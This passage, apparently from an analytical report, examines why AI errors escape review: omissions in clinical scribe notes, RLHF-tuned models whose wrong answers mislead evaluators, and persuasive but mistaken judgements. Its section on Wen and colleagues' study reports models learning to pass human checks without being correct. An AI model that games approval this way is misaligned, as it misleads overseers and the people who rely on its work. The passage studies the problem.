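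The researchers scored 14 models with a measure that combines precision and detection rate. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. In a comparison test, the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them. Three models scored about 99.5% on insertions in poems, but only between about 30% and 74% on deletions from poems. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for reviewers because a good draft has few gaps.

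The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, and a sentence about wizards stands out in a nineteenth-century poem. The clinical benchmark is fairer in this respect because its added and altered statements look like the rest of the note. Developers have since released stronger models than those of 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the same pattern appeared in the clinical tests of 2026.

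Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because of how they process text. A model relates each piece of text to other pieces through a mechanism called attention, and a deleted line leaves no piece to attend to. When they put a visible marker wherever they had deleted a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a marker shows where to look and how many lines are gone, which would also help a human reader. Markers are also not a practical fix, because anyone who could place them would already have found the omissions.

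### Turning absence into checks for presence

If a judge is good at checking what is there, one way to catch omissions is to give it something to check. Fox and colleagues built a four-step pipeline that does this.

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. A typical consultation yields about 39.
2. A second model removes facts that are duplicates or that the transcript does not support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
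3. For each fact on the list, a model answers whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all. It takes a second look at any fact that seems absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

If the list includes "the patient is allergic to clindamycin", a reviewer can check whether the note records that allergy and get a definite answer, instead of searching for omissions with no obvious starting point.

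On the constructed notes, this pipeline detected 24.6% of those with an omission and 39.7% of those with a critical omission, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. A single long prompt that instructed a model to do the listing and checking itself detected more, 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, but wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. A program had produced this prompt by repeatedly rewriting prompts and keeping the better ones. The prompt worked only when the model could reason at length before answering. It cost about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but its flag was only a score below 10, so the reviewer had to reread the note without knowing why it was flagged.

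These are improvements on a very poor baseline. If 15 of every 100 notes had an omission, the better method would still miss nine or ten of those 15.

Much of the pipeline's success comes from answering for each fact separately and acting on even one missing fact. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the finished list but still asked for one overall score, its ability to rank a pair correctly rose only from 0.57 to 0.63, whereas separate answers brought it to 0.79. Acting on a single missing fact matters because losing one fact among nearly 40 barely changes the average, even if that fact is an allergy. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

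Listing the source's facts and checking a draft for them can miss invented statements, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any listed fact. When the researchers ranked pairs by the share of listed facts each note contained, the pipeline scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than all eight ordinary designs. A thorough review therefore has to check the source's facts against the draft to find omissions, and the draft's statements against the source to find false ones.

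### Facts that survive in another place

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. For example, the examination section may omit a finding that the doctor's conclusion relies on. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate alone would produce.

The methods can reasonably pass such a note if the next doctor reads all of it, since no information has been lost. However, in 55 of the 61 such notes in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor in a hurry who looks only at the allergy list will not see an allergy mentioned in the plan. Whether this counts as an omission therefore depends on how people use the document. Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately, but have not tested it.

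### Real notes and the researchers' interests

Unlike ordinary notes, each constructed note has exactly one deliberate gap. The researchers therefore also ran three methods on 261 notes from the census, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error. They kept the thresholds from the constructed notes.

| Method | Constructed notes: detection rate | Constructed notes: false-alarm rate | Scribe notes: detection rate | Scribe notes: false-alarm rate |
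|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| List-and-check pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds did not transfer, and the single prompt flagged nearly half of the notes in which the census had found no omissions. Some of those flags were probably correct, because the census panel was so strict about what counted as an omission that many of its "clean" notes must lack something. With a stricter threshold, the prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%, but the researchers chose that threshold using the same notes, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new ones. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes it knew to be complete, which requires first solving the original problem of establishing that a note is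 complete.

The pipeline's flags were more informative. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and a rough comparison of the wording suggests that in 34 of those 45 it identified the same missing fact as the census.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. The pipeline also resembles the procedure used to build the test, since both start by listing the facts in a transcript, and the same model did the listing. Such a pipeline could do well by reproducing the answer key. However, a simpler list-and-check method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, ranked omissions just as well. Fox, the physician who designed the study, reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge without knowing which was which, and sided with the pipeline in all ten. Composo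 has published its prompts and test notes, so others can repeat the work on the benchmark.

### Whether people miss omissions too

The finding that automated judges miss omissions far more often than false statements may not apply to people. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures they could find on human reviewers but did not test any themselves. Only one of the studies they collected compares the two kinds of error. In that study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of each.

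The other figures do not allow a comparison between the detection of omissions and of false statements. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports, where the surrounding sentence often reveals that a word is missing. Neither figure has an equivalent for false statements. In a third study, two physicians judged whether medical texts contained an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time, but none of the errors was an omission.

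The case for equal human performance therefore rests on a single study of a different task. If the result holds, it is probably because false statements are also hard to notice, not because omissions are easy to find. A physician who knows roughly what a message about a new drug should say may notice a missing warning but may not doubt a false sentence that reads well. Fox and colleagues found no data on how often people notice that a fact is missing from one section when it still appears under another heading. If people miss these omissions too, changing how notes are laid out may be part of the remedy.

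## Why wrong answers can look right

A false sentence from a language model often reads as well as a true one. The model learned the style of expert writing from both true and false text. Its developers then tuned it towards answers that people approve of and, through testing, removed the most visible faults first. The remaining errors also lack many of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people recognise one another's mistakes.

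### Learning the form of expert writing

A language model first learns by predicting how a passage of text continues, and training adjusts it to assign a higher probability to the real continuation. No step checks whether the passage is true, so a mistake in a textbook trains the model in the same way as the correct statement beside it.

Models learn many facts because facts recur in the training text and help with prediction, but form recurs far more often. A model can invent a convincing legal citation because the standard format appears constantly in that text, while the volume and page number of a little-known case may appear only a few times.

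Readers normally have good reason to treat style as evidence of knowledge, because someone who writes like a cardiologist has usually studied cardiology for years and learned its vocabulary along with its facts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge model answers, concludes that fluent language and citations strongly shape those judgments and can mask factual errors. The study also calls for larger samples that include experts in fields such as health, so it is weak evidence about how professionals read work in their own field.

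A model's fluent writing is poor evidence that it can spot errors in a text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether more than 50 models could identify which sentences were grammatical, using examples written by linguists in 30 languages. Models that translated competently did little better than chance. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, the best model reached 0.36, and the models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. For example, a model that writes Finnish like a native speaker may accept a word ending that a Finnish child would reject. The linguists kept the sentences that were hardest for current models, so the scores don't measure how often models miss ordinary mistakes.

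Recent models also mix plausible but wrong claims with correct ones. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of several outcomes a materials-science study reported. On questions with more than one right answer, 83% of the general-purpose models' errors included at least one outcome that the study did not support, and 49% included every right answer plus at least one unsupported outcome. A reviewer who found the first two claims in such an answer correct might well stop checking. GPT-6 Astra added unsupported outcomes to a complete answer on 19% of these questions, compared with 35% to 49% for the other four general-purpose models, but it left out right answers on 30%. The benchmark supplied the plausible wrong options, so these rates may not apply to free writing.

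### Rewarding what people approve of

After training a language model on text, developers usually tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well when people can recognise a good answer. When they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well, both get the same rating, and tuning no longer favours the correct one. If the wrong answer reads better, tuning favours the wrong answer.

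Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models, one for a programming task and one for a reading task. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Their judgments were scored against a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem. In the reading task, 35 people saw which of two answers to a question about a long passage the model had chosen, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

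The evaluators judged outputs from before and after tuning without knowing which was which. The researchers tuned the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of this particular kind of task. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how their evaluators checked.

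| Task | Evaluators' error rate before tuning | After tuning | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

After tuning, the evaluators' error rate on programs was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The share of wrong programs they caught fell from about 70% to 52%. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They spent slightly longer on each program from the tuned model, so lack of effort does not explain the result. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

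However, the reward may have been more flawed than in ordinary tuning. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage, so it had no basis for rewarding correct answers. The language model received only the beginning of each passage, which they estimate was too little to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. They repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Tuning then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

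Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that other developers also truncate long inputs and that a reward model without access to the passage is like a busy person who has no time to check it. The comparison is reasonable for someone who approves a summary without opening the document, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these limits. The critics did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. Truncation affected roughly a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, although it comes from ten students and one small model of an earlier generation.

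Two experiments found that tuning can make answers sound better while making their content worse. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on a marketplace test it also increased unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and misleading true statements. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that when models were tuned to sound warmer, without using approval as the reward, wrong answers to factual questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points for medical questions.

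Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding answers that a program has verified, which is possible in much of mathematics and coding. For work such as business advice, there is usually no such test to catch answers that are persuasive but wrong.

### Removing visible faults first

Testing can make the remaining errors harder to see on average, even if it makes no individual error more convincing. Suppose a system's output contains 100 errors, 80 visible to testers and 20 hidden. Suppose also that testing and repair remove 95% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones.

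| | Before testing | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Hidden share | 20% | | 82% |

The total number of errors falls from 100 to 22, but the hidden share rises from 20% to 82%, even though the testers removed errors of both kinds and added none. Someone who learned what this system's errors look like before the repairs would now be looking mainly for a kind that has almost disappeared.

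The testers would also overestimate the improvement. If they ran the same tests again, they would find about 6 of the 22 remaining errors, compared with 78 of the original 100. The number of errors they found would have fallen by 93%, but the actual number by only 78%.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. Testing to find faults concentrates on hard or suspicious cases. Measuring reliability requires a sample that resembles ordinary use and a dependable way to judge whether each output has failed. Even a well-chosen sample does not help if the person judging the outputs misses hidden errors, as physicians may when they evaluate their own scribe notes.

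Errors in the tests can have a similar effect. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected question sets on which models already scored so well that they seemed to have little left to learn. In most of the original sets, more than half of the apparent model errors came from wrong labels or badly written questions. After the corrections, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every set, although the tasks were simple. A developer who attributed a model's few errors on the original sets to faulty questions would usually have been right about most of them, but would have missed the model's real mistakes.

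*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared automated social-science projects with and without human checkpoints. Without checkpoints, weak research designs and infeasible analyses could end up in publication-ready outputs. The checkpoints greatly reduced critical failures, but a substantial share of projects still had designs that could not support a causal claim. Unlike an infeasible analysis, which may stop when someone tries to run it, a weak design can still produce a complete paper.

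### Missing signs of human error

Professions have had a long time to develop safeguards against human error. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the examples of casinos that rotate their dealers, hospitals that count surgical instruments and businesses that use double-entry bookkeeping. Human errors also tend to come with warning signs. People make more mistakes when they are tired or know a subject poorly, and they often admit what they don't know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will answer some with "I don't know".

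Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors come at seemingly random times, without clustering around particular topics, and that models express the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. If so, a reviewer can't rely on checking only the difficult parts of a document, and ten correct paragraphs are weaker evidence that the eleventh is correct than they would be if a person had written them. They also acknowledge that models resemble people in some ways. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers in an opinion poll.

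Later evidence suggests that the claim about clustering was too broad. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall, with errors concentrated in questions that required reasoning with conditional probabilities or concerned scientific knowledge that was still changing. A geneticist could use that pattern to decide what to check. But on the hardest questions, different models gave the same wrong answers, so a second model's agreement would not have been good evidence that an answer was correct.

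Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. This can expose errors that vary between attempts. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. Repetition helps less when a model keeps making the same mistake, because the most common answer is then wrong.

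*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. However, as the title indicates, agreement between repeated answers does not reveal which problems the models still usually get wrong.

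### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

When a model declines to answer, its user knows to look elsewhere. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether this warning was disappearing. They gave 32 models from 2020 to 2023 questions involving sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers.

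Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but non-answers almost vanished in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced many of them. Accuracy and the number of wrong answers can therefore rise together. Suppose an old model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and gives no usable answer to 50. A new one gets 60 right and 38 wrong, and declines two. The new model is twice as accurate, but its user receives nearly twice as many wrong answers.

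Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the outputs. People rarely mistook wrong answers for correct ones on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On the other tasks, there was almost no level of difficulty at which such mistakes were rare. People often accepted a wrong answer even when they could tell that the question was hard. Most participants were not experts, so professionals working in their own field might do better.

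The description "less reliable" in the paper's title depends on counting non-answers as safe. Many of the early models' non-answers were irrelevant text rather than admissions of ignorance, and were useless to anyone who needed an answer. But irrelevant text is easy to spot, so replacing it with a plausible wrong answer makes the failure harder to notice.

The study excluded models that use reasoning techniques or outside tools, which are now common. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but these examples can't show how common the problems are. The original study found that larger and tuned models were more stable, though not completely stable, when a question was reworded. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found large differences in this stability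 between newer models. On instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% to 88.0% when it also had to succeed on slightly altered versions, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

Newer models often decline questions that have no answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) asked seven models for forecasts without any basis, for choices between equally good options, and about things the researchers had made up. About three-quarters of the time, the models correctly replied that the answer could not be determined. Telling them to reason step by step made some models much worse at this and barely affected others. However, professionals usually need a system to recognise when it lacks the answer to a question that has one, which is a different ability.

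Declining to draw a conclusion can also mean missing a correct answer. In one *FrontierMat* problem, GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated part of a result but declined to infer the final comparison the study reported. A cautious researcher might welcome that, but the benchmark counts it as a missing answer.

A model can say how confident it is in an answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) repeats an earlier finding that models trained only on text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after RLHF. That result is four years old and may not hold for current models. Poor calibration matters because people respond to confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025),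 participants relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time, with some differences between languages.

### When fewer errors outweigh worse visibility

A system with fewer errors may be the better choice even if the remaining ones are harder to see. Suppose a reviewer, like the testers in the earlier example, catches 95% of visible errors and 10% of hidden ones. Without testing, the reviewer catches 78 of the 100 errors and leaves 22. After testing, only 22 errors reach the reviewer, who catches about 6. The detection rate falls from 78% to 25%, but the client receives about 16 errors instead of 22. If the reviewer stopped checking after testing, the client would receive 22 errors, the same number as with review alone.

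This conclusion holds even if hidden errors are more harmful, because testing removed some of those too. The earlier comparison of legal systems came out differently because the more accurate system made more errors that its reviewer missed. Tuning a system to win human approval can also increase the number of missed errors. After such tuning in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more of the wrong programs, while accuracy barely improved.

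Some hidden faults also matter little, even in large numbers. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults caused a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testing that first catches the faults that cause failures most often can therefore achieve most of the possible improvement while leaving many faults in place. However, an error that goes unnoticed because it looks right, rather than because its trigger is rare, may occur every day.

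The calculation also assumes that people use the improved system for the same amount of work. If they trust it more and give it four and a half times as much work, the system again makes about 100 errors, but 82 of them are hidden instead of 20. Whether people are worse off depends on how many errors they made when they did that extra work themselves, and how many of those their colleagues caught.

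## Errors of judgement and why they resist review

An error of judgement is a poor weighing of considerations where no rule or record settles the answer and competent people may differ. A brief with accurate citations may still rely on the weaker of two arguments, and a treatment plan with correct doses may be too aggressive for a frail patient. A reviewer who doubts a citation can look for the case, and one who suspects that a clinic note omits an allergy can go back to the recording, but there is no equivalent check for an error of judgement.

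### Judgement, calculation and recall

Suppose a language model drafts a letter advising a client whether to accept an offer to settle a lawsuit. The deadline for replying is a matter of recall, and a lawyer can check it against the offer. The total of the client's losses is a calculation, and anyone with the invoices can repeat it. The client's chance of winning at trial, which the letter puts at 60%, is a judgement. A lawyer with the same file might put it at 70%, and no document could prove either estimate wrong.

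*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) places such judgements between questions of fact or computation and matters of taste. Film critics can differ about a film as much as they like, but professionals expect their colleagues to differ from them on a matter of judgement only to a limited extent. Judges might pass quite different sentences for the same ordinary fraud, but they would all reject a one-dollar fine or a life sentence.

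Some errors of judgement are therefore easy to spot. A lawyer would immediately question a letter that gave the client a 99% chance of winning a closely contested case. The errors that are hard to catch in review fall within the range of judgements that competent people find acceptable, and that range may be much wider than they realise.

The settlement letter contains two kinds of judgement. The estimate of 60% is predictive because it is meant to match a true value, even if nobody ever learns that value. The advice to settle is evaluative because it also depends on how much the client can afford to lose. A reviewer may agree with the estimate and still think the advice is wrong.

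### Slips and mistakes

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips, in which someone carries out a good plan badly, from mistakes, in which the plan is wrong. A lawyer who means to write $200,000 and types $20,000 has made a slip, while one who sues the wrong company has made a mistake, even if every document in the case is flawless.

People tend to notice their slips sooner than their errors of judgement, because a slip differs from what they meant to do. After an error of judgement, each step goes as intended, so nothing seems wrong until the result disappoints. Reason cites a study by David Woods of nuclear power plant crews in simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses of the plant's condition, which only outsiders noticed.

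Reviewers of a learned system's draft are also outsiders, but they probably benefit less from that than the crews' outsiders did, because they usually read the draft before thinking about the problem. The crews' outsiders had not started from the crews' diagnosis. A lawyer who reads a draft letter recommending settlement will probably check whether its argument is coherent, and may never consider what they would have advised from the file alone.

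Mistakes and errors of judgement overlap but are not the same. If a lawyer's plan fails because the lawyer misremembered a filing deadline, the plan was a mistake, but looking up the deadline would have exposed it. An error of judgement can remain even after someone has confirmed every fact.

### Credence goods

The client is in a worse position than the reviewer. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) describes product qualities that a buyer cannot assess even after normal use. Economists now call products with these qualities credence goods. A patient whose surgeon removes an appendix feels much the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, whereas a buyer can see the colour of a shirt before paying and can judge a meal by eating it.

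Settlement advice is a credence good in this sense, because a client who accepts $200,000 never learns what a jury would have awarded.

An unnecessary appendix operation is easier to detect than a wrong estimate of the chance of winning a lawsuit. A pathologist can examine the appendix and report whether the operation was necessary, so the patient lacks only expertise and access. After a lawsuit settles, no specialist can determine what the chance of winning was. The lawyer who reviews the letter knows far more than the client and would catch a misstated rule, but may have little advantage over the model in estimating that chance.

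### No record, and the use of second opinions

The argument that errors of judgement resist review starts from the premise that no record settles the answer. For example, a legal database holds thousands of past cases, but it can't contain the outcome of a case the client has yet to bring.

*Noise* calls many professional judgements nonverifiable. Some are conditional, such as a prediction of what would happen if a country went to war, which nobody can test if the country stays at peace. Others concern a future so distant that the people making the judgements will never have to answer for them. Insurance underwriters almost never find out whether they priced a particular policy too high or too low.

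The best reply is that independent second opinions can take the place of a record. Suppose five lawyers read the client's file without seeing the draft, and all put the chance of winning between 65% and 75%. If the letter gives 40%, the client has good reason to doubt it, although no document contradicts it. Doctors and courts have long relied on panels for the same reason.

The reply holds only if the opinions are independent. Kahneman and colleagues tell a story from Nathan Kuncel, a psychologist who was helping a school's admissions office. One reader rated each application and passed it on, with the ratings, to a second reader. Kuncel suggested hiding the first ratings so they would not influence the second reader. The school said it had once done that, but had switched because the readers disagreed so often.

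A professional who reads a model's recommendation before approving it is in the same position as the school's second reader, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Asking a second model does not necessarily help, since different models can give the same wrong answers to hard questions, as the medical genetics benchmark showed. An independent opinion requires someone to redo much of the work, which is often the work the system was meant to save.

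### Disagreement among experts, and noise audits

A reviewer's disagreement with a draft does not show that the draft is wrong, even when the reviewer is independent. If a draft letter gives a 60% chance of winning a case and the reviewer would give 70%, the letter's estimate may be closer to the truth. A reviewer who always substitutes their own view will sometimes replace a better judgement with a worse one.

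Experts can differ considerably in their decisions on the same research papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading conference on artificial intelligence, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. The two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they agree on only half of those, each accepts 12 or 13 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on about 25 in all.

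One committee's rejection of a paper therefore doesn't prove that the committee was wrong or that the paper was bad. But when two judgements aim at the same true value and differ, at least one of them must be wrong. Kahneman and colleagues define noise as variability in judgements that should be identical. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer to any case, by giving the same cases to several people and comparing their responses.

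The book describes such a noise audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote five realistic cases for underwriters and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Employees each judged two or three cases independently, without knowing that the study was about their disagreements. For pairs of employees who had judged the same case, the researchers calculated the difference between their figures as a percentage of the pair's average.

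The median difference between two underwriters' prices for the same case was 55%. For example, where one underwriter would charge $9,500, another would charge about $16,700. The median difference between adjusters was 43%. Most executives at the company had guessed 10% or less. At an asset management firm, 42 experienced investors valued the same stock from the same one-page description, and the median difference was 41%.

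These results weaken the claim that disagreement reveals nothing about error, but they also show how large an error can pass as a reasonable difference of opinion. An underwriter reviewing a draft quote of $12,000 would have little reason to object if respected colleagues charge anything from $9,500 to $16,700. The underwriters did not know how widely they differed, because the company normally gave each case to only one of them.

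A noise audit also misses errors that everyone shares. *Noise* defines bias as the average error and noise as the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the judgements. It measures overall error as the average of the squared errors, which equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. In the book's example, a retailer's forecasters predict a market share of 44% on average, with a spread of 10 percentage points. The true share is 34%, so the bias is also 10 points and overall error is 100 + 100 = 200.

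Averaging the forecasts of four independent forecasters would cut the noise term from 100 to 25, for a total error of 125. Even a thousand forecasters could not bring the total below 100. Now suppose a learned system forecasts 44% every time. Its total error is 100, half that of a single forecaster, and it has no noise. It would get a perfect result in a noise audit even though every forecast is 10 points too high.

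Replacing the forecasters with this system would reduce error but also remove the disagreements that might have led someone to check the forecasts. An audit that compares the system with independent people may still reveal the shared error, but only if those people don't overshoot too.

### One verdict and many trials

Outcomes don't reliably settle disagreements about whether a judgement was right, because they often come late, depend partly on luck, and never show what would have happened under the other choice.

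In the settlement example, suppose the client receives $400,000 after winning at trial and nothing after losing. The trial costs the client $50,000 either way, and the other side offers $200,000 to settle. The expected value of going to trial is the chance of winning multiplied by $400,000, minus $50,000.

| Chance of winning | Average award | Value of trial after costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
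| 60% | $240,000 | $190,000 | Settle, by $10,000 |
| 62.5% | $250,000 | $200,000 | Neither |
| 70% | $280,000 | $230,000 | Go to trial, by $30,000 |

The two lawyers' estimates differ by only ten percentage points but lead to opposite advice. (The table assumes that the client cares only about the average result. A client who could not survive losing $50,000 might sensibly settle even at 70%.)

Suppose the client refuses the offer, loses, and ends up $50,000 poorer instead of $200,000 richer. Even a client with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten, but the advice to go to trial now looks terrible. A loss has a probability of 40% under the first estimate and 30% under the second, so it favours the lower estimate only slightly. Someone who had thought both estimates equally likely to be right would now put the odds at about 57 to 43 in favour of 60%. After a win, the odds would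 be about 54 to 46 in favour of 70%.

The verdict also makes the error seem much larger than it was. Going to trial when the true chance of winning is 60% costs the client $10,000 on average, and settling when it is 70% costs $30,000, but the difference between winning and losing is $400,000. If the client settles, there is no verdict to learn from.

The natural way to check judgements is to track outcomes over many cases. *Noise* explains that a large set of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, although no single forecast is right or wrong. A law firm could test its own estimates this way.

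It would need a lot of trials to tell 60% from 70%. A common standard is a two-sided test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. With 60% as the starting assumption, the number of trials is approximately:

((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 181

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and 0.1 is the difference between the two estimates. In 180 comparable trials, clients with a 60% chance of winning would win about 108, and clients with a 70% chance would win about 126. With only 100 trials, the same test would detect the difference little more than half the time. A lawyer who takes five such cases to trial each year would need 36 years to reach 180.

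Individual professionals seldom see enough comparable cases to learn how good their estimates are. Enough cases to assess a learned system's estimates could accumulate much faster, because hundreds of lawyers might use the same system. However, lawsuits can take years, and the developer may replace the system before the verdicts arrive. The law firms would also have to share information about confidential cases.

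The cases that reach trial are also a selected group. If clients with estimates below 62.5% settle because of the system's letters, most verdicts will come from clients with higher estimates. The firm could then learn whether the system's high estimates are too high, but not whether its low estimates are too low and lead clients to settle when they should have gone to trial.

A good record over many cases doesn't establish that any particular estimate is right. Suppose 65% of a law firm's clients would win at trial. A system that told every client 65% would be accurate on average, but it would give the same estimate to a client with a hopeless case as to one with an overwhelming case. Outcome tracking is therefore much better for deciding whether to use a system than for reviewing its advice to one client.

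### Persuasive reasons and the consultant experiment

Without a record or an informative outcome, a reviewer has to rely heavily on the reasons in the draft, which can be persuasive whether or not they are sound. For example, a model that can write a convincing letter advising a client to settle can probably also write one advising the client to go to trial.

*Noise* suggests why such a letter can satisfy a careful reader. People stop working on a judgement when their answer seems to fit the evidence, and this feeling doesn't depend on any information about whether the answer is right. In the book's example, 115 business students estimated the chance that a fictional candidate for chief executive, described as successful but abrasive, would last two years in the job. Their answers ranged from 10% to 95%. A letter in which the evidence is already arranged to fit the conclusion may give a reviewer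 the same feeling with less effort.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this problem. It first appeared as a working paper in 2023 and was published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026. The researchers assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of how to write instructions for it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the design and results.

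In one difficult task, consultants had to recommend which brand a company should focus on, using figures from a spreadsheet and subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Warwick Business School that consultants who used AI were wrong more often, yet evaluators rated their recommendations as higher in quality because they were so persuasive and well written. A manager choosing between recommendations by their apparent quality could easily have picked the wrong one.

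Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* reports a comment by BCG analysts that even participants who were warned the tool might give wrong answers did not challenge its output. The overview may have made matters worse by increasing confidence in the tool, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show why the group given the overview did worst.

The experiment is limited evidence about current systems or ordinary consulting. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the researchers deliberately chose a case that it would get wrong. On the other task, developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The brand case also had a correct answer, which is how the researchers knew who was wrong. In most real strategy work, nobody has a correct answer to check against, and people might choose the better-written report.

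### Splitting a judgement into parts

A reviewer can resist persuasive writing by splitting a judgement into parts and checking each separately. In the brand case, the reviewer could have listed the points made in each interview and checked whether the recommendation accounted for them. This resembles the list-and-check method for finding omissions, and it might have exposed the missing point before anyone considered how well the report read.

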